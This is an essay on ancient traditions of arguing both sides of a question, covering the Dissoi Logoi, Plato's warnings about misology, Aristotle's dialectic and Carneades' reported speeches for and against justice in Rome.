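Each speaker says "I am an initiate", but "I" refers to a different person each time, so each makes a different claim. If the initiate's name is Callias, then "Callias is an initiate" is true whichever of them says it. The example shows that we sometimes need to know who is speaking to tell whether a sentence is true, and for a sentence like "it is raining" we also need to know when and where. It does not show that any single claim is both true and false.

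To argue that true and false differ, the author first applies the identity thesis to itself, much as Democritus did with Protagoras' claim about man as the measure. He asks its defender whether his own statement is true or false. If the defender says "false", he admits that true and false differ, and if he says "true", then by his own thesis the statement is also false. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that every statement is both true and false. But the example of the people in the row only has to show that some sentences are true when one person says them and false when another does.

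The author then makes the more promising point that a statement is true when "the true" is mixed with it. Wolfsdorf takes "the true" to be the fact or event the statement is about. On his reading, a true statement consists of the words together with the fact, and the identity side compared only the words. That would be the right answer to the example of the initiates, but the text seems to break off before the author develops it.

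### What the author was doing

The author comes closest to naming the general mistake in section 5. He sets out an argument that the same thing is both heavier and lighter, since a talent weighs more than a mina and less than two talents. The argument continues that the same things both exist and do not exist, since what is here is not in Libya. He responds to the claim that a man both exists and does not exist by asking whether the man exists in some particular respect or in every respect. The same question would have cleared up most of section 1, but he never goes back to ask whether illness is good in some respect or in every respect.

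He also says "I" on both sides. In section 1 he joins the people who say that good and bad are the same, and a few paragraphs later he joins their opponents. In the next three sections he argues for the identity thesis in the first person and introduces the difference thesis as something people say, though in section 2 he then says he is amazed at the argument about the pile. Molinelli reports that some scholars think he preferred the difference theses, while Robinson thought he preferred the identity theses because their arguments are usually better. Molinelli himself thinks it is impossible to tell what the author's real view was, and Wolfsdorf leaves the contradiction unresolved.

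In Antiphon's speeches both fathers say "I", and no one is confused, because each speech has its own speaker. The *Dissoi Logoi* may have a single writer playing two parts without labelling them. He seems to commit himself more in the later sections. In section 5 he rejects the view that the mad and the sane say and do the same things. In section 6 he calls the arguments against teaching wisdom simple-minded, but does not conclude that it can be taught. In section 7 he attacks the choice of officials by lot and gives the other side no speech.

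The text's purpose is also uncertain. Robinson first took it for a sophist's lecture notes, partly because the author keeps adding that the same goes for the rest, which looks like a reminder to give more examples. He later thought it could just as well be a manual of arguments for students. Molinelli objects that the phrase only extends a conclusion from a few cases to all of them, and that the speeches are complete as they stand. He thinks the author was trying to attract pupils by describing what they would learn in section 8 and offering the earlier sections as samples.

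Wolfsdorf also reads the text as an advertisement, but he thinks the author means to confuse his readers and then offer them the skill that will clear up the confusion. In section 8 the author says that a man with this skill knows the truth about things, and that if he knows what is just, he will know its opposite too. Wolfsdorf's reading would explain why the author leaves the earlier puzzles unsolved, but so would carelessness. Wolfsdorf admits that he can't explain why section 7 is there. A teacher could also have used the same speeches both to advertise a course and to teach it.

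If the *Dissoi Logoi* is an advertisement, its author promises more than he can deliver. He argues that a man who knows the art of speaking knows everything, because people make speeches about everything. But a man can learn to speak about medicine or law without knowing either subject.

### Why it survives with Sextus

The text survives because someone copied it after the works of Sextus Empiricus. Molinelli counts 22 surviving manuscripts of Sextus that end with it, from the fourteenth to the sixteenth century. The copyists did not know who wrote it, and their heading leaves open whether Sextus did. If either of the ancient dates is right, he could not have, since both are some five centuries or more before his time.

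Wolfsdorf supposes that an editor added the text as an early example of skeptical argument, sometime between Sextus' lifetime and the fifteenth century. Molinelli thinks Sextus had probably read it himself, because passages in his books on ethics resemble it closely. More speculatively, he suggests that Pyrrhonists knew it before Sextus did. Diogenes Laertius mentions that Zeuxis, a friend of Aenesidemus, wrote a work on double arguments, but those arguments could have been Zeuxis' own.

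Even if Sextus used the text, its author need not have been a skeptic. He never says that his paired arguments are equally strong or recommends suspending judgment. In section 8 he promises knowledge of everything, which no Pyrrhonist would do. The text's position in the manuscripts is evidence only of what a later reader thought it resembled, and other readers thought differently. In 1570 the printer Henri Estienne published it in an appendix of Pythagorean writings, apparently just because it was in Doric.

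## Plato's warning and Aristotle's defense of two-sided argument

A student who finished the *Dissoi Logoi* would have heard a case for and against each claim about good and bad, and might not have known which side to believe. Plato thought enough experiences like this could turn a person against argument altogether. Aristotle, who spent about twenty years in Plato's Academy, recommended that his students practice arguing both sides.

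### How people come to hate argument

Plato's *Phaedo*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1914, takes place in prison on the day Socrates dies. Socrates argues that the soul survives death, and his friends are convinced until two of them, Simmias and Cebes, raise objections. Simmias suggests that the soul might be like the tuning of a lyre, which does not outlast the instrument. The others then wonder whether they can judge such questions at all.

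Before replying, Socrates warns them against misology, the hatred of argument, and says that nothing worse can happen to a person. He says it develops in the same way as hatred of mankind. A man who knows little about people trusts someone completely, then finds out that his friend is dishonest. After this happens several times, especially with those closest to him, he decides that nobody is any good. Socrates blames the man himself. If he had understood people, he would have known that very good and very bad people are both rare and that most are in between.

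Hatred of arguments develops the way hatred of people does, though Socrates does not say that most arguments, like most people, are somewhere in between. Someone with no skill in judging arguments accepts one, later decides, rightly or wrongly, that it is false, and then does the same with another. In the end he concludes that no argument is sound. Socrates says this happens above all to people who spend their time on disputation (*antilogikoi logoi*, a phrase related to *antilogia*, the word for opposed arguments). They think they alone have discovered that everything goes up and down like the tide in the Euripus, a strait where the current keeps reversing. *Misology and the Soul as a harmonia* (2023) identifies aspiring philosophers as the people most at risk, which fits the comparison, since the worst betrayals come from those a man trusted most.

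The words "rightly or wrongly" matter because a man who accepts an argument and later rejects it was mistaken one of those times, and it may have been the second. His changes of mind therefore show that he judges arguments badly, but they don't show that the arguments were bad. Similarly, someone who adds up a column of figures five times and gets five different totals should conclude that he is poor at adding, not that the column has no total.

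But we know beforehand that a column of figures has a correct total, whereas Socrates' friends don't know that any argument can settle whether the soul survives. Socrates says only that *if* some arguments are sound, and people can learn to recognize them, it would be sad to miss the truth by blaming argument instead of oneself. He advises his friends to assume that they are not yet in sound condition and to work at becoming so. He includes himself, because he is about to die and fears that he is arguing to win on this question.

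Jacquette (2014), in *Socrates on the Moral Mischief of Misology*, finds Socrates' moral objections to misology inconclusive, and points out that justifying the rejection of argument would itself take an argument. This is a good reply to someone who offers reasons for distrusting all reasons, but it doesn't answer someone who simply stops listening, as Strepsiades does when he burns down the school in the *Clouds*. Ülgen (2025), in *Countering the Formidable Accuser*, contrasts Aristophanes, who ridicules and rejects argument, with Plato, who tries to restore trust in it by practicing it better.

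Plato attributes the hatred of argument to a lack of skill. If he is right, those who argue most should be the least at risk, yet Socrates says they are the most at risk. Plato needs to distinguish practice that makes people better judges from practice that only makes them better at winning.

### Refutation as a game

Plato draws that distinction in the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), where Socrates plans the education of an ideal city's rulers. Socrates says that people who now take up dialectic become lawless, and compares them to an adopted son who grows up in a rich family surrounded by flatterers. While the son believes the couple who raised him are his parents, he respects them more than the flatterers. When he learns that they aren't, and can't find his real parents, he stops caring about the couple and listens to the flatterers, unless he has an unusually good character.

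The supposed parents stand for the beliefs about what is just and honorable that people absorb in childhood, and the flatterers stand for the pleasures that draw people away from those beliefs. Someone asks a young man what the honorable is, he gives the answer he learned from the lawgiver, and the questioner refutes it. After many such refutations he believes that the honorable is no more honorable than shameful, which is close to what the *Dissoi Logoi* argues in its section on the seemly. The same happens with the just and the good. He no longer respects his old principles and cannot find true ones, so he lives for whatever flatters his desires.

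The young man makes a mistake in reasoning when he concludes that nothing is just. A questioner can use the stolen sword from the *Dissoi Logoi* to refute his rule against stealing from a friend, but that shows at most that he can't define justice. Most people can't state the grammar of their own language either, yet they speak it correctly. Plato's point is more about psychology than logic. The young man held his beliefs because of where they came from, and once he loses confidence in the source, he has no other reason to resist what he already wanted to do.

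Socrates adds that boys who first taste refutation treat it as a sport. They imitate the people who refuted them, and like puppies they enjoy tearing at anyone who comes near. After refuting many people and being refuted by many others, they quickly distrust everything they used to believe, and give philosophy a bad name.

Socrates' remedy is to keep dialectic from the young. Future rulers study mathematics first and begin dialectic only after they turn thirty, if they have proved steady. They then study only dialectic for five years. After that they spend fifteen years in military commands and other offices, and at fifty the best of them go on to study the good itself. Socrates expects an older student to copy someone who seeks the truth rather than someone who contradicts people for fun.

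Plato is only postponing refutation. A few pages earlier, Socrates says that nobody knows what the good is unless he can defend his account of it against every test. The real Socrates was famous for questioning young men, so some readers, including the historian George Grote, thought that Plato had changed his mind. Shorey disagrees, pointing out that Plato often shows Socrates talking to boys in a simpler and more encouraging way, and that Plato is friendlier to refuting the young in the *Sophist*, which Shorey considers a later work.

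The drawback of the delay is that it protects false beliefs as well as true ones. In Plato's comparison, the couple who raised the boy are not his real parents. Keeping this from him makes sense if someone will later help him find his real parents. Plato thinks the teachers in his ideal city could do this, but a father in Athens had no such teachers to wait for.

### Aristotle on arguing opposites

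In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle condemns Protagoras' promise to make the weaker argument the stronger, but he also says that a speaker should be able to argue for opposite conclusions. He reasons that a speaker who knows both cases is less likely to miss how things stand, and can answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He adds that the speaker should not actually persuade people of both, since nobody should persuade others to do wrong. To the objection that a skilled speaker can do great harm, Aristotle replies that the same is true of strength, health, wealth and generalship, and of every good thing except virtue.

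That reply deals with the harm speakers do to other people. In the *Republic*, Plato worried about what the training does to the student, and Aristotle says less about that. In the *Topics*, his handbook of dialectic, Aristotle warns against arguing with just anyone, because arguing with someone who will try anything to avoid losing always leads to bad argument. He also says that people who wonder whether they should honor the gods and love their parents need punishment, not an argument. So he excludes some moral questions from debate at any age, whereas Plato wanted people to wait until they were ready to debate them.

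In the *Topics*, Aristotle recommends that students look for arguments both for and against any claim, and that they look for what is wrong with each argument as soon as they find it. If they have nobody to argue with, they should argue with themselves. A student who only collects arguments ends up like Plato's young men, with a case against everything. Looking for the flaw in each argument gives students practice at finding flaws, which the haters of argument can't do.

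Aristotle also teaches "conversion", a way to turn an argument around. If some premises together prove a conclusion, and the conclusion is false, then at least one premise must be false too. A student can therefore deny the conclusion, keep all the premises but one, and get an argument against the one left out. The dead boy's father in Antiphon could have argued like this:

1. Anyone who kills by accident should be punished.
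2. The thrower killed the boy by accident.
3. So the thrower should be punished.

Someone who denies the third statement and keeps the first has to conclude that the thrower did not kill the boy, which is what the thrower's father says. Someone who denies the third and keeps the second has to conclude that not everyone who kills by accident should be punished, as many people would say today. The logic is equally good in all three arguments. It shows that nobody can accept the first two statements and reject the third, but it doesn't show which of the three to give up. To decide that, a student has to ask which is least credible.

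### A judge who has heard both parties

At the start of the *Topics*, Aristotle lists three uses for dialectic: training, conversations with ordinary people, and philosophy. In conversation, it helps to know what most people think, since dialectic starts from the other person's beliefs. In philosophy, someone who can raise difficulties on both sides of a question will more easily tell truth from falsehood. Aristotle adds that dialectic is the way to discuss the first principles of a science, which the science can't prove because all its proofs start from them.

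Dow (2021) explains in *Dialectic, Persuasion and Science in Aristotle* that raising difficulties on both sides does leave people more confused than before, and that progress comes from working through those difficulties. One of his examples is whether people who act against their better judgment know that they are acting badly. They seem to know, since they say so themselves, but it would be strange if someone really knew that an act was bad and did it anyway. Aristotle resolves this by distinguishing having knowledge from using it. A man who is drunk or asleep still has his knowledge but is not using it, and a man overcome by desire may be in a similar state. Each side was therefore right about something, and neither would have drawn the distinction without the other's objection.

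The premises in dialectic are what Aristotle calls reputable opinions, which are those accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the wise. According to Dow, working through a puzzle may leave one answer that fits all of these opinions, or several. If no answer fits them all, people learn which opinions they would have to give up to accept each answer. They can then choose the answer that keeps the most credible ones.

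In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle compares a difficulty to a knot, which nobody can untie without knowing how it is tied. He says that people who start an inquiry without going through the difficulties don't know where they are heading and wouldn't recognize the answer if they found it. He also says that someone who has heard all the competing arguments must be in a better position to decide, like a judge who has heard both parties to a case.

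A judge who hears only one party can't tell what that party has left out. The comparison with a judge is less helpful in explaining how to reach a verdict. Athenian jurors always heard both parties, and some must still have voted for the wrong one. Aristotle says in the *Topics* that once people can see what follows from each of two hypotheses, they only have to choose correctly between them, which takes a natural ability to prefer the true to the false. Dow finds it plausible that most of the work lies in setting out the drawbacks of each answer. But the people in the *Phaedo* who hate argument have lost confidence in that ability, and Aristotle does not say how they could tell whether they have it.

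The same practice also helps people win. Aristotle points out that a student with a stock of arguments on both sides can force an opponent to concede a point, and he advises students to hide where their questions are leading. Dow argues that the uses of dialectic are united by the way it improves the participants' understanding. The advice about hiding fits this view badly, unless it is meant to make the exercise harder for the person answering.

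### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Aristotle says that what is true and what is better are by nature almost always easier to prove and more persuasive than the opposite side. This combines a claim about rational support with a claim about persuasive force. He concludes that if a court decides wrongly, the fault lies with the speakers who should have won.

*Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric* (Dow, 2014) traces both to Aristotle's optimism about what people believe. Aristotle thinks people are naturally inclined toward the truth and usually reach it. A speaker who starts from his listeners' beliefs will then mostly be starting from truths, and if he reasons well he will mostly end with truths. A dishonest speaker can exploit their false beliefs, but his opponent can usually draw more support from their other beliefs.

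Dow's example of a misleading argument shows why the opponent matters. A speaker praises Helen for her compassion because she often visits sick people in hospital. He knows that she was collecting debts from several of them but does not mention it. Listeners who conclude that she is compassionate are reasoning well from what they have heard, but may be wrong. An opponent has good reason to mention the debts. More generally, only a speaker whose account is false has to hope that some facts don't come up.

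Thorp (2012), in *Aristotle's Rhetorodicy*, thinks that commentators have overlooked how much Aristotle is claiming. If truth tends to win, people can settle a question they don't know the answer to by debating it. Thorp limits this to political and legal speeches, where someone argues the other side, and excludes speeches of praise such as funeral orations. He suggests that Aristotle may have slipped from "a debate will discover the likely truth" to "a debate will likely discover the truth". The first claim means only that a debate shows what seems true. The second follows only if what seems true is usually true, which is the same optimism that Dow describes.

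That optimism fails when a whole audience shares a mistake. Nearly everyone in Aristotle's time, including Aristotle, believed the earth stands still. A speaker who said it moves would have been right but would have had to argue against what his listeners took for granted. Aristotle also defended slavery, and a speaker who wanted Athens to free all its slaves would have found few shared beliefs to start from. Aristotle says "almost always", so a few such cases don't refute him. But they mean an audience can't rely on his claim without some reason to think its shared beliefs are mostly true.

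Dow notes that Aristotle says in other passages that listeners let their likes and dislikes cloud their judgment, can't follow long chains of reasoning, and need crowd-pleasing devices to hold their attention. Dow replies that their shared beliefs could still be mostly true. This supports the claim that truth is easier to prove, but gives less support to the claim that it is more persuasive, since a sound argument won't move people who can't follow it.

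If Aristotle is right, the true side should win more than half the time when the speakers are equally skilled. Speakers of unequal skill can test this by debating each question twice, before different audiences, and swapping sides. Suppose a strong speaker and a weak one do this for a hundred questions. The strong speaker wins 85 debates when he has the true side and 65 when he has the false side, so the weak speaker wins 35 with the true side. The true side has then won 120 debates out of 200, compared with about 100 if truth made no difference. The strong speaker has won 150. In this invented case, having the true side helps, but skill helps more, and if the strong speaker always took the false side, the true side would lose 65 debates out of 100.

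A list of debates that the true side lost is therefore weak evidence against Aristotle. The better speakers may have been on the other side, and many of history's most destructive speeches had no opponent to answer them. People also tend not to debate questions with obvious answers, so the debates that take place are probably those where truth has the least advantage. Strong evidence against him would be a long series of debates between well-matched speakers in which the true side won half the time or less.

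Aristotle's claim is hard to test because he blames the speakers when truth loses. If the only evidence that a speaker was less skilled is that he lost while defending the truth, no defeat could count against the claim. Plato risks the same problem when he tells people to blame themselves rather than argument. Both need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the result in question, such as how well a speaker does when he changes sides, or whether people with more training change their minds less often.

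A test also needs a way to tell which side was right without relying on the audience's verdict. For matters of fact, the organizers can pick a question whose answer they know and the audience does not, as researchers have recently done with language models. But Aristotle's claim also covers what is just and what is better, and the organizers would have to decide those moral questions themselves before they could tell whether the right side had won.

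## Carneades' speeches for and against justice

Plato wanted nobody under thirty to practice dialectic. Arcesilaus, who headed Plato's school within a century of his death, argued against whatever thesis his listeners proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* compares the school's dialectic to Socrates' method, which also involved arguing from other people's premises without having to accept them.

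Arcesilaus' main opponents were the Stoics, a rival school in Athens. They held that some impressions are so clear that they could not be false, and that a wise person accepts only those and so never has mere opinions. The Academics answered that a false impression can be just as clear. For example, someone who meets Pantaleon in good light may feel certain that he is looking at Pantaleon's twin, Leon. If no impression meets the Stoics' standard, a wise person who keeps to it must suspend judgment about everything. The Stoics thought this absurd, but it followed from their own account of wisdom, so it was up to them to repair it.

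Arcesilaus and his successors usually argued only against a theory and left its believers to defend it. Carneades, who led the school about a century later, is famous for once arguing both sides himself.

### The embassy to Rome

Around 158 BC, Athens was short of money and plundered the town of Oropus. Terwagne (2007), in *Interpréter l'ambassade des trois philosophes en 155*, uses scattered ancient reports to piece together what followed. The Oropians complained to Rome, and the Senate passed the case to the Greek city of Sicyon. The Athenians failed to appear, and the Sicyonians fined them 500 talents. In 155 BC, Athens sent the heads of three philosophical schools, none of them Athenian by birth, to ask the Senate for relief from the fine: Carneades, the Stoic Diogenes of Babylon, and Critolaus, who led Aristotle's school.

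While they waited for the Senate, the philosophers gave talks. The historian Polybius, who heard them, described Critolaus' speaking as polished, Diogenes' as restrained, and Carneades' as violent and fast. According to Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder*, Carneades so impressed young Romans that they gave up their other pleasures to pursue philosophy. Most Romans were pleased, but Cato, a former censor who was nearly eighty, complained in the Senate that the magistrates were keeping men in the city who could talk anyone into anything. He wanted a quick vote so that the philosophers could go home and lecture to Greek boys, and young Romans could go back to listening to their laws and magistrates.

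Plutarch thinks Cato feared that the young would come to prefer a reputation for words to one for deeds in war. He adds that Cato had nothing against Carneades in particular but despised philosophy in general. Pliny the Elder gives a different reason, that it was hard to tell what was true when Carneades argued, which is closer to Plato's worries. The embassy succeeded anyway. The Senate cut the fine to 100 talents, and the travel writer Pausanias says Athens never paid even that.

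Plutarch does not mention any speeches about justice. The fullest report of them is in Lactantius's *The divine institutes*, a defense of Christianity written more than 450 years after the embassy. Lactantius says that Carneades spoke at length in praise of justice, with Cato and the orator Galba listening, and that the next day he refuted everything he had said. Lactantius disapproves because he thinks a philosopher's opinions ought to be settled, and he sees the speeches as only an orator's exercise in arguing both sides.

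### What remains of the first speech

Almost nothing of the speech for justice survives. Lactantius says that Carneades collected Plato's and Aristotle's arguments for justice so that he could refute them afterwards, but does not say what the arguments were.

In the third book of Cicero's *On the Republic* (trans. C. W. Keyes, 1928), a former consul named Philus repeats what he says was Carneades' second speech. He first describes justice, which he is about to attack, as a virtue that looks outward, exists for other people's advantage, and loves them more than itself. Hahm, in *Plato, Carneades, and Cicero's Philus* (1999), adds from a later summary by Lactantius that justice gives each person his due and treats everyone fairly. Mas, in *La embajada del 155 a. C.* (2020), thinks these ideas owe more to the Stoics than to Plato or Aristotle, whom Lactantius did not know well.

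### The speech against justice

Philus is reluctant to argue against justice. He says he will be covering himself with mud, but that people who dig for gold do the same, and justice is worth more than gold. Laelius, who will answer him, reminds the others that Philus often argues the other side because he thinks this is the easiest way to find the truth. Cicero's text survives mainly in a damaged manuscript discovered in 1819, and Hahm estimates that we have at most about 40 percent of the speech. Lactantius, who had the complete text, fills some of the gaps.

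Philus first claims that justice is a product of government. If it were natural, he says, it would be the same for everyone, as heat and cold are, or bitter and sweet. But Egyptians worship a bull, and the Persian king Xerxes burned the temples of Athens because he thought it wicked to shut gods up inside walls. Cretans think piracy honorable. Gauls think it disgraceful to grow grain, so they go out armed and take other people's. Rome forbids the tribes beyond the Alps to plant olives and vines, which keeps up the value of its own, and people call this prudent but not just. Standards also change within a single city. After the Voconian law limited what women could inherit, a Roman lawyer had to give different advice than he had in his youth.

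Heat and bitterness are awkward examples, since Plato used a wind and a sick man's food to illustrate how such things differ from person to person. Varying laws show only that people disagree about justice, much as the customs in the *Dissoi Logoi* show that they disagree about the seemly. Philus expects this reply from his opponents, who will say that laws vary but good men follow what is really just, which is to give everyone his due. He then asks what is due to animals, because Pythagoras and Empedocles, whom he takes seriously, held that harming an animal is a crime. The text breaks off there. His point was probably that "his due" doesn't tell us what is just until someone says what each creature is due, and that philosophers disagree about this too.

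If laws do not come from nature, Philus says, people make them for their own advantage. He thinks the happiest arrangement is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is an endless exchange of wrongs. People too weak to be sure of the first settle for a bargain neither to do wrong nor to suffer it, so weakness is "the mother of justice". Glaucon makes much the same argument in Plato's *Republic*, and Philus borrows his next example from there too. He imagines a good man whom everybody takes for a criminal and blinds, brands and drives out, and a wicked man whom everybody admires and gives offices and money. He asks who would be mad enough to hesitate over which to be.

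Philus says the same goes for states, since no people would rather be just slaves than unjust masters. A pirate captured by Alexander the Great told him that the same wickedness drove them both, though the pirate had only one ship. Roman monuments praise generals for extending the empire, which they could do only by taking someone else's land. The argument concludes, in a passage preserved by Lactantius, that if the Romans wished to be just and give back what belonged to others, they would have to return to their huts and live in poverty. Philus jokes that only the Arcadians and the Athenians prepared for such a demand, by claiming that their ancestors had sprung out of the ground like field mice.

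Carneades then turned from nations to individuals. Lactantius gives four cases in which a good man has to choose.

| Case | If he is just | If he is wise | What justice costs him |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is selling an unhealthy house, or a slave who runs away, and only he knows the fault | He tells the buyer | He keeps quiet | A low price, or no sale |
| A seller offers him gold, thinking it is copper | He points out the mistake | He keeps quiet and buys | The full price of gold |
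| He is shipwrecked, and a weaker man has got hold of a plank | He leaves him the plank | He pushes him off | He drowns |
| His army is fleeing, and he meets a wounded man on a horse | He leaves him the horse | He throws him off | The enemy kills him |

In the first two examples the just man loses only money, and Carneades allows that a man can be poor and content. In the last two he dies. Carneades also makes sure that nobody will find out, since only the seller knows about the house and there are no witnesses in the middle of the sea. This deals with the objection that wrongdoing is never worthwhile because the wrongdoer lives in fear of punishment, which Philus attributes to people whom Keyes takes to be followers of Epicurus. Cicero elsewhere reports another of Carneades' examples, which Goh mentions in *Scepticism at the Birth of Satire* (2018). Someone whose death would benefit you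 is about to sit on a hidden viper. You would be wicked to say nothing, but nobody could prove that you knew.

In Lactantius' version, the weaker man already has the plank, so the stronger man can get it only by force. Keyes summarizes the case as two men clutching the same plank, which is more favorable to the stronger man because neither has the better claim.

### The dilemma

Lactantius says that Carneades divided justice into two kinds and argued against both. Civil justice means keeping the laws that people have made for their own benefit. It is wise because it serves their interests, but for the same reason it isn't really justice. Natural justice means respecting other people's interests at the expense of one's own. It is really justice, but it isn't wise, because a shipwrecked man who refused to take a plank from a weaker survivor would drown.

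The argument has force against anyone who holds these three beliefs:

1. A just man will not kill an innocent person to save his own life.
2. A wise man does what is to his own advantage, and staying alive is to his advantage.
3. A just man is always wise.

The case of the plank shows that these claims cannot all be true, but, as with Aristotle's "conversion", it doesn't show which one to give up. Carneades' listeners might drop the third and admit that a man sometimes dies because he is just. A Stoic would attack the second, because he thinks virtue is the only real good, so nobody gains by doing wrong, even if he survives. Or one could say that wisdom includes caring about other people, so a man who considers only his own advantage isn't wise.

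None of this shows that there is no natural justice, and the plank example even depends on it. The example troubles us because we think it wrong to push the man off, although no court will ever hear of it and no custom covers it. Someone who had accepted everything Philus said about Egyptians and Gauls ought to find the case easy. Carneades avoids contradicting himself by concluding that either there is no justice, or there is and it is the height of folly. But his evidence for the first option is evidence against the second, which assumes that justice exists. A listener who finds both persuasive has probably not noticed that he is changing his mind about whether it does.

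### Laelius' reply

In a much-quoted passage, Laelius answers Philus that true law is right reason in agreement with nature. It applies to everyone, never changes, and is the same at Rome and at Athens. No senate or assembly can release anyone from it. God is its author and its judge. Anyone who disobeys it is running away from himself and denying his human nature, and for that reason suffers the worst penalty, even if he escapes what people usually call punishment.

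This is a fair answer to the list of customs, since people can disagree about an unchanging law, just as they can disagree about the size of the sun. But in what survives, Laelius describes such a law without offering a way to find out what it requires, and a Gaul could claim that right reason was on his side too.

On the empire, Laelius says that a war is just only if a state fights it for revenge or in defense, after declaring it or first demanding redress, and that Rome won its dominion by defending its allies. If all of Rome's wars had been like that, Romans would not have to give the land back and move into huts. Whether they were is a question for historians, and Laelius complains that Tiberius Gracchus violated the treaty rights of Rome's allies. Laelius also argues that nature gives the better power over the weaker for the good of the weaker, as the mind rules the body, but any conqueror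 could say the same. Mas finds this part of the reply especially poor. Mas also points out that Laelius objects to ruling by force partly because such an empire may not last. That is an argument from advantage, which Philus said lay behind justice.

Lactantius complains that Laelius went around the hard cases as if they were a pit in the road, and that he defended only civil justice. The second complaint is unfair, because Laelius describes a law that no senate can repeal, which is clearly natural justice. That passage survives only because Lactantius copied it out in a later book.

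The first complaint is harder to dismiss, because Lactantius had read the complete speech and the surviving fragments do not mention the plank or the horse. Laelius does have the materials for an answer. If wrongdoing damages a man more than death does, then the man who pushes another off the plank loses more than he saves, and so isn't wise. Laelius also says that virtue counts riches and kingdoms as merely human things. But Philus had asked for a reason to believe this, and telling a drowning man that he would be "fleeing from himself" states the belief without supporting it. In one stray sentence, which editors assign to Laelius, the speaker agrees that an anxious and hazardous justice does not suit a wise man. If he was talking about the plank, he had conceded the argument, but nobody knows what he was agreeing with.

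Lactantius then tries to give a better reply. He first denies, unconvincingly, that a just man would ever be in such a situation. He says such a man has no reason to go to sea for foreign goods or to fight in a war, and heaven would protect him if he did. He soon grants that it could happen, and says that the just man would die rather than kill. He argues that this is not folly, because people admire the two Pythagorean friends and do not call them fools. One pledged his life as surety for the other, who came back to die so that his friend would not. The example is a good point against Carneades' assumption that a wise man always puts his own survival first, although it is easier to see why someone would die for a friend than for a stranger on a plank.

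Lactantius gives two further reasons that conflict. He says that the wise man avoids evil by definition, so whoever takes the plank is merely cunning, as animals are. He also says that if death were the end, it would be very foolish not to look after one's interests in this life, but that the just man is wise because immortality will repay him. If the first reason is right, the just man needs no repayment. The second accepts Carneades' view that wisdom means pursuing one's own advantage, and adds only that immortality is worth more than what the just man gives up.

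### Whether Carneades gave the speeches

Historians do not doubt the embassy, and Carneades very probably showed off his eloquence in Rome. The evidence that he gave the pair of speeches on justice there is much weaker. Mas counts only three ancient writers who say he did: Cicero, Lactantius and the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian. Lactantius took his account largely from Cicero. Quintilian wrote over a century after Cicero and may have relied on him too.

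Powell (2013), in *The Embassy of the Three Philosophers to Rome in 155 BC*, argues that Cicero invented the public lectures on justice. Mas reports one of Powell's main arguments, that the writers who describe the ambassadors' public talks do not say they were about justice, while those who describe the speeches on justice do not say they were public. If Powell is right, Cato wanted the philosophers gone for reasons unrelated to the speeches on justice.

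Kotarcic (2024), in *Cicero Carneadeus*, mentions two other reasons for doubt. In 45 BC, some six years after writing the dialogue, Cicero had to ask his friend Atticus what business had brought Carneades to Rome. Cicero's contemporary Philodemus covered the embassy in his history of the Academy but probably did not discuss the speeches, though the text is badly damaged.

Goh admits that Cicero might have made the lectures up, but thinks it plausible that stories about Carneades arguing for and against things in Rome began soon after the visit. The poet Lucilius, who died about four years after Cicero was born, has the god Neptune say that nobody could explain some difficult question even if the underworld sent Carneades back. This shows that Carneades was a byword for cleverness in Rome well before Cicero wrote, but not that anyone connected him with justice. Carneades' student Clitomachus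 recorded a story about the trip in which a Roman praetor teases Carneades for thinking that Rome is not a real city, and Carneades replies that Diogenes the Stoic is the one who thinks so. Cicero had read that book, so he had at least one source close to the event, but as far as we know it did not mention the two speeches.

Even if Carneades did speak against justice in Rome, Philus cannot be repeating him word for word, because Philus ends with a dispute from his own consulship in 136 BC, nineteen years after the embassy. The classicist John Glucker distrusts the speech because it contains Roman details that Carneades could not have known, and he suspects that Cicero also added the parts that resemble Glaucon's speech in Plato's *Republic*. The second suspicion is weaker, since Carneades was head of Plato's school and would have known the *Republic* himself. Jean-Louis Ferrary proposed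 that Cicero took the arguments from a treatise by Clitomachus, not from a record of what Carneades said in Rome, and Hahm finds Ferrary's case against Philus' claim convincing.

The remark about the huts is the most doubtful part. An ambassador asking the Senate for a favor would have been rash to call the senators robbers, particularly when Athens had just plundered Oropus. Mas adds that some Romans of Cicero's time saw their empire as plunder, but that it is much less clear whether anyone did in 155 BC. Carneades could have used the cases of the plank and the horse in any lecture in Athens. They are probably his, or at least his school's, whether or not he presented them in Rome.

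### What the pair was for

Carneades spoke for justice first and against it second. Cicero reverses the order, having Philus attack justice before Laelius defends it. As Mas remarks, the last speaker has the advantage with an audience, so the order can affect which speech persuades, though not how well either supports its conclusion. Cicero evidently wanted justice to win and wasn't sure that the arguments would be enough. Mas thinks that the speech he wrote against justice is good and that the one he wrote in its defense is bad.

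Lactantius says that Carneades argued both sides so that he could refute anyone who asserted anything. His most likely target was the Stoics, who held that a just man is always wise. They also held that every animal is by nature attached to itself and its own survival, and that justice grows out of this attachment. But a man in the water beside an occupied plank has to go against either justice or his attachment to his own life. If Carneades did give the speech in Rome, Diogenes, the head of the Stoic school, may have been in the audience.

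A refutation of this kind proves nothing about justice itself. Lactantius makes this point in a shorter version of his book, which Mas quotes, where he says that Carneades attacked justice only because its defenders had no firm case for it. He adds that Carneades never really believed the just man was a fool and wanted to show that the truth was hidden, because his school taught that nobody can fully grasp anything. This fits what we know of the first speech, in which Carneades collected other people's arguments and left the refutation for the next day, as someone testing a defense would.

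It fits less well with the idea that he wanted his listeners to suspend judgment because the two sides were equally strong. If the second speech refuted the first, the sides were not equal, and a listener who went by the speeches alone should have concluded that justice is either foolish or unreal. The two could balance only if the first speech survived the second, and nobody reports that it did. Romans who had believed in justice all their lives did not need much of a speech in its favor, though, so one strong speech against it might have brought them to the middle. But then the balance would have depended on what they already believed, and Carneades would have needed a different pair of speeches for an audience that did not already believe in justice.

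The evidence best supports the view that Carneades was showing how weak the usual defense of justice was, with the Stoics' version as his main example. A listener who had accepted justice only because of that defense could still end up suspending judgment. He should do so about the theory that justice is natural and always wise, but he may still be sure that it is wrong to drown a man for his plank. Quintilian says that even philosophers who argue both sides have to live by one of them, and that Carneades himself was not an unjust man.

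## Academic skeptics on accepting the more persuasive side

Quintilian's remark resembles a much earlier Stoic objection that someone who accepts nothing cannot act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the Stoics thought that a person acts by assenting to an impression that he should do something, and that this assent is the impulse that moves him. On this view, a hungry man who suspends judgment about everything never assents to the impression that he should eat, so he starves.

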